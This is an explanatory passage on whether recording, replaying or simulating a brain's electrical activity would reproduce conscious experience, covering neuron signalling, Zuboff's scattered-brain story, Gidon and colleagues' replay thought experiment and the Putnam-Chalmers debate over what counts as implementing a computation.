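# Does Copying or Simulating a Brain's Electrical Activity Produce Experience?

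## Recording, replaying and simulating a brain's electrical activity

Neurons, the nerve cells of the brain, communicate largely by brief electrical pulses. Neuroscientists can record those pulses, make neurons repeat them, and write computer programs that generate similar ones. Whether any of this would also reproduce the experience that went with the original pulses is an open question in the philosophy of mind and the science of consciousness. Experience, or consciousness, means what it is like to see, feel or think something. There is no stricter definition that everyone accepts, and the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, describe it only as what fades in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia.

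Some of the disagreement comes from the word "copy", which people use for a recording of neural activity, for neurons that a machine forces to repeat a recorded sequence, and for a program that generates new activity. An argument that works against one can fail against another.

### How neurons signal

A neuron has a voltage across its membrane. At rest, the inside of a typical cell is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) below the outside. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage, and most of these changes soon fade. If the voltage rises past a threshold, perhaps 15 millivolts above rest, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms (ions) rush in, and the voltage jumps by about 100 millivolts and drops back within a millisecond or two. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. A rise that doesn't reach the threshold produces no spike, not even a small one.

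The spike travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it triggers the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which bind to receptors on the receiving cell and cause ions to flow. This flow moves the cell's voltage towards its threshold at some synapses and away from it at others.

Recording a neuron means measuring its voltage over time. An electrode inside the cell gives the whole voltage trace, including changes too small to trigger a spike. Electrodes outside the cell usually give only the times of its spikes. The firing pattern is the list of which neurons spiked and when. Neither kind of recording contains the strengths of the synapses or the rule by which a cell turned its inputs into a spike, although an analyst can sometimes infer them.

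Nobody has a complete recording of a human brain. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues cited in 2022 had 65,536 channels. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or roughly 1.3 million per channel.

### Recording, replay and simulation

A recording is a stored firing pattern or voltage trace, and it does nothing until something reads it. The same is true of a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, point out that a static file containing a connectome lacks the dynamics of a brain, however accurate the map.

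In a replay, a device forces each neuron to repeat its recorded activity, whatever the other neurons do. In living cells, a voltage clamp would do this by injecting current to hold each neuron's voltage at a commanded value. Gidon and colleagues illustrate replay with two neurons. During the recording, one neuron fires and its spike makes the other fire slightly later. During the replay, both neurons fire at the same two moments, but the device causes both spikes. The earlier spike still travels along its axon but has no influence on whether the other neuron fires. A replay can also run on a computer, where a program reads the recording and switches each unit on or off at the recorded times.

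A simulation has no schedule. It is a running program that computes each unit's next state from the present states and a set of rules. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, sets out one such rule, from a brain model that Izhikevich and Edelman published in 2008:

M · dv/dt = k(v − vᵣ)(v − vₜ) − u + I

Here v is the neuron's voltage, vᵣ its resting value and vₜ its threshold. M is the capacitance of the membrane, I is the current arriving from other neurons, k is a constant, and u is a recovery term that lowers the voltage after activity. Without u and I, a voltage between rest and threshold falls back to rest, because the first bracket is positive and the second negative, which makes their product negative. Above threshold both brackets are positive, so the voltage rises faster and faster, which starts a spike. The program adds the change in voltage over a short time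 step to v, does the same for every other neuron, converts any spikes into new values of I, and repeats, without using any recorded spikes.

For this reason, a simulation can respond to events that never happened to the original. Researchers at the Blue Brain Project, for instance, can apply new stimulation to their virtual tissue and measure the response. A simulation meant to reproduce one particular brain, closely enough to behave as that brain would, is usually called an emulation.

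According to the forum essay *Is the mind a program?*, a simulation's rules must predict the brain's later state from its earlier one without using any details the simulation leaves out. A program that tracks only spikes would have to predict the next spikes from the present ones without any information about neurotransmitters. If the firing of real neurons depends on more than present spikes, the program must include those other factors, or its spikes will diverge from the brain's.

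### A circuit of three neurons

Suppose neuron C receives synapses from neurons A and B. Each spike from A or B raises C's voltage by 10 millivolts, and C's threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. One spike is not enough to make C fire, but two together raise its voltage by 20 millivolts, so C fires only if A and B both fire. Engineers call a device that behaves this way an AND gate.

An experimenter can excite A, B, both or neither. She once excites both, all three neurons fire, and she records their activity. She then writes a simulation that adds 10 for each of A and B that fires, and has C fire if the sum reaches 15. She also sets up a replay, in which a controller uses the recording to make A, B and C fire as they did before, no matter which of A and B she excites.

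| Neurons excited | C in the live circuit | C in the simulation | C in the replay | The recording in its file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | fires | fires | fires | no output |
| A only | silent | silent | fires | no output |
| B only | silent | silent | fires | no output |
| neither | silent | silent | fires | no output |

On the run she recorded, an observer who saw only whether C fired could not tell the circuit, the simulation and the replay apart. The replay gives the wrong output for the other three inputs.

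The number of rows the replay gets wrong depends on which run she recorded. Had she recorded the circuit with only A excited, the replay would keep C silent on every row and match the live circuit on three of the four rows. C in the replay would still not depend on the inputs to A and B. The same fault appears if she interferes inside the circuit. If she excites both A and B but blocks the synapse from A to C, the live C falls silent, and so does the simulated C once she sets A's contribution to zero, but C still fires in the replay of the original recording.

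Philosophers call such facts counterfactuals because they describe what a system would have done if its input or state had been different. "If A had stayed silent, C would have stayed silent" is true of the live circuit and of the simulation on the recorded run, but false of the replay. Kanai and Ma include counterfactuals in their definition of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it actually performs. The system's states must follow the steps of the computation across the whole range of inputs and disturbances for which the computation is defined, so a match found afterwards in a single recorded run does not count.

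Getting every row right may not be enough, because a lookup table with the four correct answers would always give C's output, but it doesn't need to contain an A or B that acts on C. Kanai and Ma therefore ask what happens when an experimenter interferes with a system's internal parts as well as its inputs. A lookup table has no corresponding parts to interfere with.

The A-B-C circuit also has no memory, whereas neurons in a brain feed back on one another, so a small difference now can change all later activity. Kanai and Ma use a toy circuit with two on-off variables, x and y, and one input. At each tick, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input was 1, and otherwise 0. If both variables start at 0 and the input gives one pulse at the first tick, the output x runs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and keeps alternating. A device that stores and displays this list,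 which they call a trace player, matches the circuit's output exactly. But if a second pulse comes straight after the first, the circuit's output becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and stays at 1, while the trace player keeps alternating.

### Two claims about copies

One side of the dispute holds that a copied firing pattern only stores information and performs none of the operations that produce experience (the storage claim). The other side holds that experience depends on the signals themselves, so the same signals would produce the same experience (the signal claim).

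The storage claim is easiest to accept for a file on a disk, where nothing happens. It takes more argument for a replay in living tissue, because the neurons fire, ions cross their membranes, and neurotransmitters reach the next cell. Anyone who applies the claim to a replay has to say that these events do not constitute the right operations.

Many people who argue this way are computational functionalists, who hold that performing the right computation is enough for experience, whatever the material. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, describe a computation as a process in which inputs trigger rule-governed changes of state that lead to an output. A file doesn't change state, and a replay changes state in ways that don't depend on input. A simulation changes state in response to its input. A computational functionalist can therefore make the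 storage claim about recordings and replays and still expect experience in a sufficiently accurate simulation.

A simulation represents what it models but doesn't necessarily instantiate it. To instantiate something is to actually have a property or be a thing of a certain kind. A weather program represents rain but doesn't produce any. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, so it instantiates addition as well as representing the calculator. People who agree on every detail of a brain simulation can still disagree about whether experience is more like rain or addition.

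*A theory of neural emulators* (2024) puts forward a version of the signal claim, hypothesising that artificial activation of neurons can produce all neural states, including those that underpin conscious states, even in networks with complicated feedback. Gidon and colleagues (2022) start from the related hypothesis that the firing of neurons causes consciousness, but they adopt it in order to challenge it.

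Philosophers would express the signal claim using supervenience. One kind of fact supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. For example, the average height of a class supervenes on its members' heights because the average cannot change unless someone's height does, although heights can change without changing the average. If experience supervenes on the firing pattern alone, the replay of A, B and C has the same experience as the live run, if any, because the firing is identical. If experience supervenes on the firing pattern together with the counterfactuals, the replay could differ in experience from the live run, but it need not.

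### Signals as a pattern and signals as currents

The word "signals" is also ambiguous. On the pattern reading, it matters which units fire and when, but not what they are made of. On the current reading, the physical event itself matters, including the ions crossing a membrane, the voltage rising and falling, and perhaps the electric field around the cell.

These readings imply opposite conclusions about a computer simulation that gets every spike of a brain right. On the pattern reading, the simulation has the brain's experience because the pattern is the same. On the current reading, the match in timing gives no reason to expect any experience, because the spikes in the computer are numbers. Brinz describes a common way to store such a number, as charge or its absence in 32 tiny capacitors. When a simulated neuron is at minus 70 millivolts, no part of the chip has to be at that voltage.

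Brinz draws the line between simulation and duplication in the same place. A simulation shares a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate also has the measurable properties that matter in the target and works by the same causal processes. What matters depends on the model one has in mind. For example, some AND gates represent their inputs by voltages and others by magnetization. A magnetic gate duplicates an electrical one as a piece of logic, but not as a piece of electrical apparatus. The brain is relevantly like the logic on the pattern reading, and like the apparatus on the current reading.

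A replay in the original neurons largely satisfies both readings because it reproduces the pattern and the membrane voltages, although an electrode may now supply current that used to come through synapses. A replay on a computer reproduces the pattern but not the ionic currents.

Defenders of both readings don't always give enough detail. Those who defend the current reading need to specify which physical events to include. Özkural (2014), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, observes that a change in a neuron's spikes also changes the chemistry at its synapses, the electromagnetic field and the computation, so all of these vary together in an ordinary brain. A device that reproduced the electrical signalling extremely accurately could still miss part of the experience if the chemistry contributes to it. Özkural also considers the possibility that the motion of electrons is what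 counts. If so, present-day electronic devices would already have something like a brain's experience, and a chip's geometry and wiring could matter.

The file is a problem for the pattern reading because it also contains the whole firing pattern, and few people would say that a disk in a drawer has experiences. A defender can add that the pattern has to occur as a series of events in time, which rules out the file but keeps the replay. But this raises the question of why occurring in time should matter if it doesn't matter whether A and B caused C to fire. Computational functionalists think that what caused C to fire does matter. They agree with the pattern reading about an accurate simulation but disagree about the replay, where every spike occurs on time but C would have fired without A or B.

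## Thought experiments in which recorded firing is played back into a brain

Nobody can replay the activity of a whole brain, so philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about imaginary replays. Gidon and colleagues describe theirs as revisiting a short story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, in which characters remove, one by one, the things that normally connect a brain's neurons.

### Zuboff's scattered brain

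In Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), a disease is destroying all of a young man's body except his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a bath of nutrients and attach a machine that can make its neurons fire in any pattern. They all accept a "neural theory of experience", according to which the activity of the nervous system determines whether an experience occurs and what it is like. They disagree about whether the activity causes the experience or is the experience, but either way they expect the project to work. To give their friend the experience of looking through a hole in a frozen pond, they make his neurons fire as they would have if he had been there.

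Then a drunken watchman falls into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Healing would take two months, so the scientists plan to run a wire between each pair of neurons that the accident separated. One of them, Cassander, objects. The group has already decided that the firing matters and that a body and a real pond are only the usual conditions for the experience. Using the wires would mean deciding the same about the closeness of the hemispheres, and he isn't sure the experience can occur without it. His colleagues ask how the hemispheres could know that wires connect them. They add that the brain would report the same experience as before if someone attached a mouth to it.

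A signal takes slightly longer to cross the wires than to cross an intact brain, and the delay would garble the pattern. Radio has the same problem. The scientists therefore fit each hemisphere with a cartridge that plays a preset series of impulses, timed to match what the other hemisphere would have sent. The two halves can now be kept in different laboratories across town. Cassander points out that the group has given up causal connection as well, since nothing that happens in one hemisphere affects the other. His colleagues again ask what difference this could make to the neurons.

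The scientists next decide that the two hemispheres don't have to run on the same day, as long as each receives the right impulses. Over ten centuries their successors divide the brain further, until each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and human attendant. By then the attendants have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order, although nobody has explained why order should matter when distance and causal connection don't.

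The project collapses when two attendants, both named Spoilar, follow its reasoning further. One of them has replaced a worn neuron with a fresh one of the same type, which everyone regards as harmless. When a neighbour's bath breaks, he realises that his own neuron could fire in place of the neighbour's, and then in place of every other neuron of that type. If order doesn't matter either, one firing of one neuron of each type is enough for every possible experience, and such firings happen in anybody's head. The other Spoilar realises that each attendant's head has perhaps millions of neurons of every type firing at any moment, so the firings for any experience are always happening somewhere. His own experiences might be just a cloud of unrelated firings. But he learned about brains through those experiences, so if the theory is true, he has no reason to trust his evidence for it. He concludes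 that the theory undermines itself unless Cassander was at least partly right.

The story works as a reductio ad absurdum, which argues against an assumption by deriving something absurd from it. The scientists defend each change by pointing out that no neuron can register it. But a single neuron can't register the overall pattern of firing either, so the same reasoning would make the pattern irrelevant, which contradicts the scientists' initial assumption that everything depends on the pattern. Someone who believes the neural theory therefore has to accept that some relation among the neurons matters. Zuboff leaves open whether it is their distance, their order in time or their influence on one another.

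In their "Reflections" on *The Story of a Brain*, printed after the story, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggest two ways to resist its ending. First, they ask what the cartridges would have to contain. In their example, if strikes closed every television station and a company mailed out devices that produced ten channels of realistic news, sport and drama, somebody would have to invent all of it. They think that only the real world is rich enough in information to supply such signals in practice. Second, they ask whether a similar argument would show that publishers need only print the alphabet once, since all books use the same letters.

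The alphabet comparison is a good answer to the Spoilars, because a book needs its letters in a certain order. It supports Cassander less. A book works even though its letters don't cause one another, so by this comparison neurons in separate baths could still produce the experience if they fired on schedule. The point about cartridges applies only to a device whose makers have to invent a lifetime of experience. Gidon and colleagues start from a recording of a real brain, which already contains the information.

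### Replaying the sight of a green light

Their thought experiment tests the hypothesis that the firing of neurons causes experience. A participant sees a green light on a screen and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every spike in her brain. They chose a simple task to avoid complications such as emotion, but they think the argument would be the same if she watched a film. They then manipulate her brain in three steps and ask the reader after each one whether she still experiences the green light.

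Step 1 is the replay, with a voltage clamp on the cell body of each neuron. The clamp is an amplifier in a feedback loop: the further the neuron's voltage is from the commanded value, the more current it injects to bring the voltage back. A simple model of this is

M · dv/dt = I + g(v* − v)

where v and M are again the neuron's voltage and capacitance, v* is the commanded voltage, I is the total current through the cell's own channels and synapses, and g is the strength of the feedback. If v* is steady, the voltage settles where the right-hand side is zero, which is at v = v* + I/g. The larger g is, the less the neuron's own currents matter. Suppose that a synaptic current of 0.1 nanoamperes would raise an unclamped neuron's voltage by 10 millivolts, as a spike from A did to C in the three-neuron circuit. With g at 10 microsiemens, the same current moves the clamped neuron by a hundredth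 of a millivolt.

In a replay, the commanded voltage follows the recording from moment to moment. Neuroscientists have done this on a small scale, using a method called action potential clamp. Gidon and colleagues cite work on the giant synapse of the squid in which researchers recorded a spike at the end of one cell and then forced the same spike on it. The next cell's response was almost indistinguishable from its response to the natural spike.

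The participant presses the button again during the replay because the replay also drives the motor neurons that move her finger. The press is therefore not evidence that she sees anything.

Step 2 disconnects the neurons. Gidon and colleagues imagine doing this with optogenetics, in which genetic modification makes cells respond to light. The receptor channels at the participant's synapses work normally until light shuts them. Once they are shut, spikes still travel down the axons and release neurotransmitters, which still bind to the receptors, but no current flows into the receiving cell. This would drastically change the firing in an ordinary brain, but here the clamps already determine it, so every neuron spikes exactly as it did in step 1. The synapses onto the motor neurons in the spinal cord still work, so she presses the button.

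In step 3, a surgeon cuts the visual cortex free, first leaving it in place and then taking it out of her head. The clamps continue to replay the recorded spikes in both the visual cortex and the rest of the brain. The surgery is somewhat realistic, since surgeons treating epilepsy remove pieces of human cortex, and researchers can keep many of the neurons in them alive for a couple of days.

### The price of each answer

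A reader who thinks the participant stops seeing green, either at the replay or when the synapses are blocked, has to reject the hypothesis, because the experience changes while the firing stays the same. A reader who thinks the change comes only when the synapses are blocked must also explain why blocking them matters, since they already had no effect on the firing during the replay. Gidon and colleagues suggest that this reader would have to give the chemistry of the synapse a central role in experience.

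A reader who thinks the experience ends at the surgery faces another problem. The neurons already couldn't influence one another, so she has to explain why cutting the tissue would end the experience. If she thinks the experience survives the cut and ends only when the regions are moved apart, then distance between brain regions matters, and she might have to ask whether a species with a larger brain has different experiences because its regions are further apart.

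If the reader answers "yes" every time, the surgeon can keep cutting until single neurons are scattered across any distance, all firing on schedule. The reader then has to say that together they experience a green light. This is the same result as Zuboff's brain of the tenth century, but the steps come in a different order. Zuboff's scientists gave up closeness before causal connection, whereas Gidon and colleagues remove causal connection at the start. A reader who thinks causal connection matters can therefore object immediately, before conceding anything about distance.

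A reader who denies that the replay produces experience gives up less than it seems. The replay matches the recorded voltages of the cell bodies, but the current comes from a different source and a neuron's spikes affect its neighbours differently. These are differences in what actually happens in the brain. So she has to give up the claim that firing is enough for experience however the firing is caused. She can still hold that neurons produce experience by making one another fire, but she then has to explain why the cause of a spike should matter.

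Attributing experience to some process other than firing doesn't avoid the problem. Gidon and colleagues extend the hypothesis to include small voltage changes, calcium levels, the release of neurotransmitters and the activity of glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells. In principle, a device could record and replay those as well, and the same question would come up. The philosopher John Searle holds that computer programs can't produce consciousness and that something about living brains does. In Brain Inspired's podcast interview *Matthew Larkum*, Larkum argues that this objection doesn't apply to the replay, because it takes place in the participant's own living neurons.

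In an older thought experiment by Zenon Pylyshyn, microchips gradually replace neurons and do exactly what the neurons did, which preserves the causal relations but not the biology. Step 1 does the reverse, so someone could consistently expect experience to survive one of these changes and not the other.

Larkum told Brain Inspired that he would probably say "no" at the replay, but that he was "very conflicted" and didn't know. Others are readier to say "yes". The neuroscientist Anna Schapiro put a similar series of cases to readers on Twitter, and the blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* reports the results. In her version, a person waves at herself in a mirror for 30 seconds, and the replay only has to produce a similar experience.

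| Case in Schapiro's poll | Respondents who expected the experience |
|---|---|
| Clamps replay every spike | 70% |
| The same, with neurotransmitters blocked | 28% |
| Neurons in laboratories around the world, firing on schedule | 24% |
| The same, but firing in the wrong order | 11% |

A poll like this measures which answers people find believable, but the largest drop in acceptance comes at a step that doesn't change the firing. At least 42% of the respondents accepted the replay and rejected the blocked synapses, so they have to explain why synapses matter when they aren't controlling anything. Many of them may have pictured the replay as a brain still working normally, with some help from electrodes, and noticed the loss of causal connection only when the description mentioned it.

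### What the theories of consciousness predict

Gidon and colleagues asked at what point in the experiment the participant would lose her experience of green under each existing theory. They argued that several theories imply she would keep it to the end, unless their proponents added an assumption.

| Theory | What experience depends on | Where the experience ends, according to Gidon and colleagues |
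|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | spikes of particular neurons | nowhere |
| Recurrent processing theory | feedback between areas of the cortex | nowhere |
| Global neuronal workspace | broadcasting of information across the brain | nowhere, though proponents may doubt steps 2 and 3 |
| Higher-order theories | the brain's processing of its own states | nowhere, with the same doubt |
| Dendritic integration theory | feedback reaching the output of certain neurons | no verdict |
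| Electromagnetic field theories | the brain's electromagnetic field | step 3, where surgery changes the field |
| Integrated information theory (IIT) | the effects neurons can have on one another | step 1 |

Crick and Koch's theory seems to fit its verdict best, because the replay preserves the spikes of any neurons they might choose. The four theories below it need a closer look.

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory connects experience with feedback, in which later areas of the cortex send signals back to earlier ones. Gidon and colleagues describe feedback as the influence by which some neurons cause spikes in others, and they argue that a device could supply those spikes instead. By that description, the replay contains the spikes that feedback would have caused, but no feedback. Their conclusion therefore follows only if feedback matters merely as a source of spikes, and other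 researchers read the theory differently. *When philosophical nuance matters* groups it with IIT as a theory on which experience depends on the brain's causal structure. On that reading, the experience ends in step 1 if feedback has to have an effect, and in step 2 if working connections are enough.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) treats the question as a matter of interpretation. Some researchers consider recurrent processing compatible with computational functionalism if it means a feature of an algorithm rather than a particular kind of wiring. This more abstract reading doesn't support the claim that a replay produces experience either, because a replay never uses its earlier results to work out later ones, as an algorithm with a loop does.

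According to the global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems, such as those for memory, speech and planning. Its proponents also describe an "ignition", in which activity suddenly spreads and then sustains itself. Gidon and colleagues point out that a device could replay these patterns of spikes exactly. In the replay, however, the speech areas would fire on schedule even if the areas that normally broadcast to them fell silent, and the clamps would keep the activity going, so it would not sustain itself. If broadcasting means that other systems can use the information, the replay has no broadcast. Unless a particular pattern of activity counts as a broadcast regardless of what the activity does, the theory does not imply that the replay produces experience.

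The implications of higher-order theories for replay are harder to settle, because higher-order theorists don't share a theory of representation. On a common version, a person consciously sees green when her brain represents itself as seeing green. Some proponents accept that this representation can produce an experience even if the lower-level state it describes is missing, so its cause may not matter to them. They still need the replayed firing to represent something. Gidon and colleagues think it does, because it exactly copies activity that was meaningful to the participant. A philosopher who thinks the brain's history fixes what its activity represents could agree. One who thinks representation requires a present ability to track things would not, since the replayed neurons would fire the same way whatever the rest of the brain was doing.

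The dendritic integration theory comes from Gidon and colleagues' own group. Dendrites are the branches through which a neuron receives signals. In the large pyramidal neurons of the cortex's fifth layer, the lower dendrites mostly receive signals that started in the senses, and the upper ones mostly receive feedback from other areas. When both sets are active together, the neuron fires in bursts. General anaesthetics disconnect the upper dendrites from the rest of the cell, and according to the theory, consciousness switches off when this happens in enough neurons. A clamp at the cell body bypasses the upper dendrites. Gidon and colleagues say the theory doesn't specify whether the dendrites' influence matters in itself or only through the firing it produces, so it doesn't settle whether the replay produces experience. According to the blog post on Schapiro's poll, an earlier version of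 their paper gave a different verdict, that experience had gone by the time the synapses stopped working.

The answer they give for their own theory would also work for most of the other theories. Anaesthesia changes both the firing of pyramidal neurons and which parts of the cell can influence that firing. In ordinary experiments where a person sees a stimulus on one trial and misses it on the next, both the firing and the effects of neurons on one another differ. Results like these can't show which of the two is responsible for the experience. *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*, a paper on experiments in animals, makes the related criticism that most theories of consciousness don't explain precisely how a brain circuit would produce it.

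Gidon and colleagues expect proponents to add a requirement that neurons causally affect one another, and they ask whether this would be an ad hoc way to avoid the scattered brain. That suspicion is reasonable for Crick and Koch's theory, but less so for recurrent processing and the global workspace, because "feedback" and "broadcast" ordinarily refer to one part of a system affecting another.

### Why would a replayed heart pump blood?

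Gidon and colleagues' best argument for the signals is a comparison with other organs. Searle wrote that nobody could digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion. This objection doesn't apply to a replay, because a replay happens in the organ itself. If a device replayed the recorded contractions of a stomach's muscles and the release of its enzymes, the stomach would digest food. If a device forced every muscle cell in a heart to repeat its recorded activity, the heart would pump blood, even though the cells no longer triggered one another. By the same reasoning, a replay in a brain should produce experience.

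They offer a possible answer themselves, which is that perhaps only experience requires the parts of an organ to act on one another. They compare the replay to a lesion study, in which researchers remove brain tissue to find out what it does, except that the replay would remove cause and effect and leave the tissue.

By itself, this answer makes the brain an exception without explaining why. But a heart also adjusts its output to the body's needs as it pumps. If a person whose heart is replaying a recording made at rest starts to climb the stairs, the heart keeps beating at its resting rate. It still pumps blood, because blood moves whenever the muscle contracts, whatever caused the contraction. But adjusting requires the heartbeat to depend on what the body needs, and a replay removes that dependence.

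The comparison shows that a replay preserves what an organ's activity directly produces. In the brain, that includes the signals that make the participant's finger press the button, but whether it includes experience is still the question. Someone who thinks that neurons produce experience as muscles produce force should expect the replay to produce it too. But if experience consists in neurons responding to one another and to the world, the replay should not produce it, for the same reason that the replayed heart fails when the person climbs stairs. This second view applies the same reasoning to both organs, so the argument from the heart is much weaker against it.

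Someone who thinks the signals are enough for experience can still ask for a further explanation. During the original recording, the heart was responding to the body's needs, and it makes the same beats in the replay. If adjustment consists only of those beats and their causes, it is easy to see what the replay lacks, because the body's needs no longer cause the beats. But someone who denies that the replayed brain has the experience must say that a green light disappeared from a person's view even though the voltage of every cell body followed the same course as before. Many people find that hard to believe, and the comparison with adjustment describes the loss without explaining why it should be a loss of experience.

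### Functionalist replies

Computational functionalists have a separate reason, unrelated to scattered brains, to insist on cause and effect. In addition to their test of interference, Kanai and Ma require that a system's internal states constrain one another if its computation is to be relevant to consciousness. One of their examples is disrupting a candidate workspace to see how the access of specialised systems changes. During replay, the disruption would change nothing, because each clamp would hold its neuron to the recording. A functionalist who accepts their requirement can therefore stop at step 1.

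Functionalists who hold this requirement need not insist on neurons. *Can consciousness be simulated?* (2022) says that a straightforward functionalist can accept another system carrying out the same function by a different strategy. On this view, the problem with the replay is that the neurons no longer perform their functions, even though they are still there.

The blog post on Schapiro's poll gives a less formal reply, starting from Dennett's question "And then what happens?" Its author says that being conscious of something involves recognising it, relating it to memories and remembering it afterwards. He thinks the person in the mirror might experience the replay and remember it if her synapses are working. Once the experimenter blocks them, she can't form memories, since the brain is thought to store memories in the strengths of synapses. Afterwards it would seem to her that she had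 blacked out. He doubts that a process that can't change a person in any way should be called an experience.

The argument from memory isn't decisive. People under some sedatives answer questions and complain of pain, then remember nothing the next day, and few would conclude that the pain wasn't real. Remembering an experience is also poor evidence that it happened. If the synapses work during a replay, the person might later remember waving twice, but one commenter on the post observed that such a replay might be like implanting a false memory, and implanting one needn't involve an experience.

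Another commenter expected chaos because the brain's own activity would interfere with the recorded spikes. That would be a serious problem for ordinary electrical stimulation, which adds to whatever a neuron is already doing, but the clamp avoids it by overriding the neuron's inputs.

The blog's author also doubts that any test could detect experience once the replay controls the whole brain, because the recording would determine all reports, behaviour and brain scans. Gidon and colleagues hope to learn from partial replays. Electrodes in the visual cortex can already make blind people see spots of light and even colours. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, then once a device controls enough of the cortex, adding electrodes should reduce the patient's visual experience instead of improving it.

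A partial replay leaves the patient free to speak, but what she says still depends on the signals that reach her speech areas. If the electrodes reproduced the output of the visual cortex exactly, the rest of her brain would receive the same signals as in normal sight, so she would say that she saw normally whether or not part of her experience had gone. If she reported poorer vision, the most likely explanation would be that the device had reproduced some spikes incorrectly.

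The disagreement would still matter in practice. Gidon and colleagues imagine researchers who study pain circuits by replaying the firing recorded during agonising pain across an animal's whole brain. If firing is enough for experience, the animal suffers each time they run the recording. But if the neurons also have to affect one another, the animal feels no more than it would under deep anaesthesia, and it cries out only because its motor neurons are repeating their recorded firing.

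A later preprint, *The Neural Replay Thought Experiment*, extends the series of cases and covers intelligence as well as consciousness. It varies the physical form in which a recorded pattern of activity occurs, and compares arguments that consciousness or intelligence has disappeared with arguments that it hasn't. If intelligence is the ability to deal with new problems, it doesn't survive the replay, since a brain that can only repeat recorded activity can't answer a new question. Having that ability depends on what the brain would do in other circumstances. An experience of green, by contrast, seems to happen at a particular time, and it is harder to see how it could depend on what the brain would do in circumstances that never arise. Functionalists who deny that the replay produces experience have to explain that dependence, or show that the causes at work during the replay are different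 enough to account for the loss.

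## Philosophical arguments over whether a recording computes anything

Functionalists who deny that a replay produces experience usually say that it no longer performs the brain's computation. To defend this, they need a test for whether a physical system performs a given computation, but the simplest test would count even a rock as performing it.

### Computing with a rock

On the simplest test, a physical system performs a computation if the states it goes through can be paired, in order, with the states of the computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988) that almost any physical system passes this test. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers sets out Putnam's proof and strengthens it before rejecting its conclusion.

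Putnam argued that a rock implements finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing the rock slightly, so he assumes that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Suppose its states in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 are s₁ to s₇, and the automaton alternates between two states, tick and tock. If the physical state a, defined as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", stands for tick, and the physical state b, defined as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", stands for tock, then the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton without input, over any length of time. Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. His example was that the wall of his room, under the right interpretation, runs the word processor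 Wordstar.

Putnam took his result to refute computational functionalism. If performing the right computation is enough for experience, and a rock performs every computation, then a rock has every experience. The result would also contradict the claim that a stored recording computes nothing. A disk in a drawer changes slightly from moment to moment, as a rock does, so it would compute whatever the recorded brain computed, even if the disk were blank.

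Chalmers objects that the rock doesn't make the right transitions. Some people object instead that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" isn't a real state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this because whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and he knows of no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support the objection.

### Chalmers's condition

For an automaton with inputs and outputs, each rule has the form (I, S) → (S′, O): if the automaton is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O. A physical system implements the automaton, according to Chalmers, if there is a mapping f from its states, inputs and outputs onto those of the automaton such that, for every rule,

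if the system is in a state s and receives an input i, with f(s) = S and f(i) = I, this causes it to enter a state s′ and produce an output o, with f(s′) = S′ and f(o) = O.

The condition covers every rule, including those that aren't used on a particular run. It also requires each step to be reliable, so that being in s leads to s′ however the system got into s. The rock meets neither requirement. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone from a into a state other than a or b. And if the automaton had further states that it didn't visit in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock would correspond to them.

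Chalmers then shows that a rock with two added parts would implement the automaton after all, as long as the automaton has no input. One part is a clock, which goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the other is a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the rock's steps from state to state reliable. With the dial at 1, the rock goes through one sequence of states, and with the dial at 2 it would go through another, so unused sequences are always available to pair with the states that the automaton didn't visit. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, because each of their states always leads to the same next state, whereas what a person does next depends on what happens to her.

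Adding inputs isn't quite enough either. If a device records every input it receives, each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and one can pair that state with whatever state the automaton would be in after the same history. By this method, a device that always outputs zero would, if given a dial and a list of its inputs, implement a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero in either case.

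Chalmers addresses this by dividing each state into parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and a rule determines the next value of each item from the current values of the items and the inputs. Each item must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, so the system has to contain parts that affect one another as the rules specify.

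The circuit of three neurons fits this format. Write 1 for a neuron that is firing and 0 for one that isn't, and let i_A and i_B be 1 when the experimenter excites A and B. At each tick,

A′ = i_A, B′ = i_B, and C′ = 1 if A and B are both 1, otherwise 0.

The circuit has eight possible states and four possible inputs, so it has 32 rules. The experimenter's recorded run uses only three of them. She excites both A and B, and the circuit goes from [0, 0, 0] to [1, 1, 0], then to [0, 0, 1], then back to [0, 0, 0]. The live circuit would also have followed the other 29.

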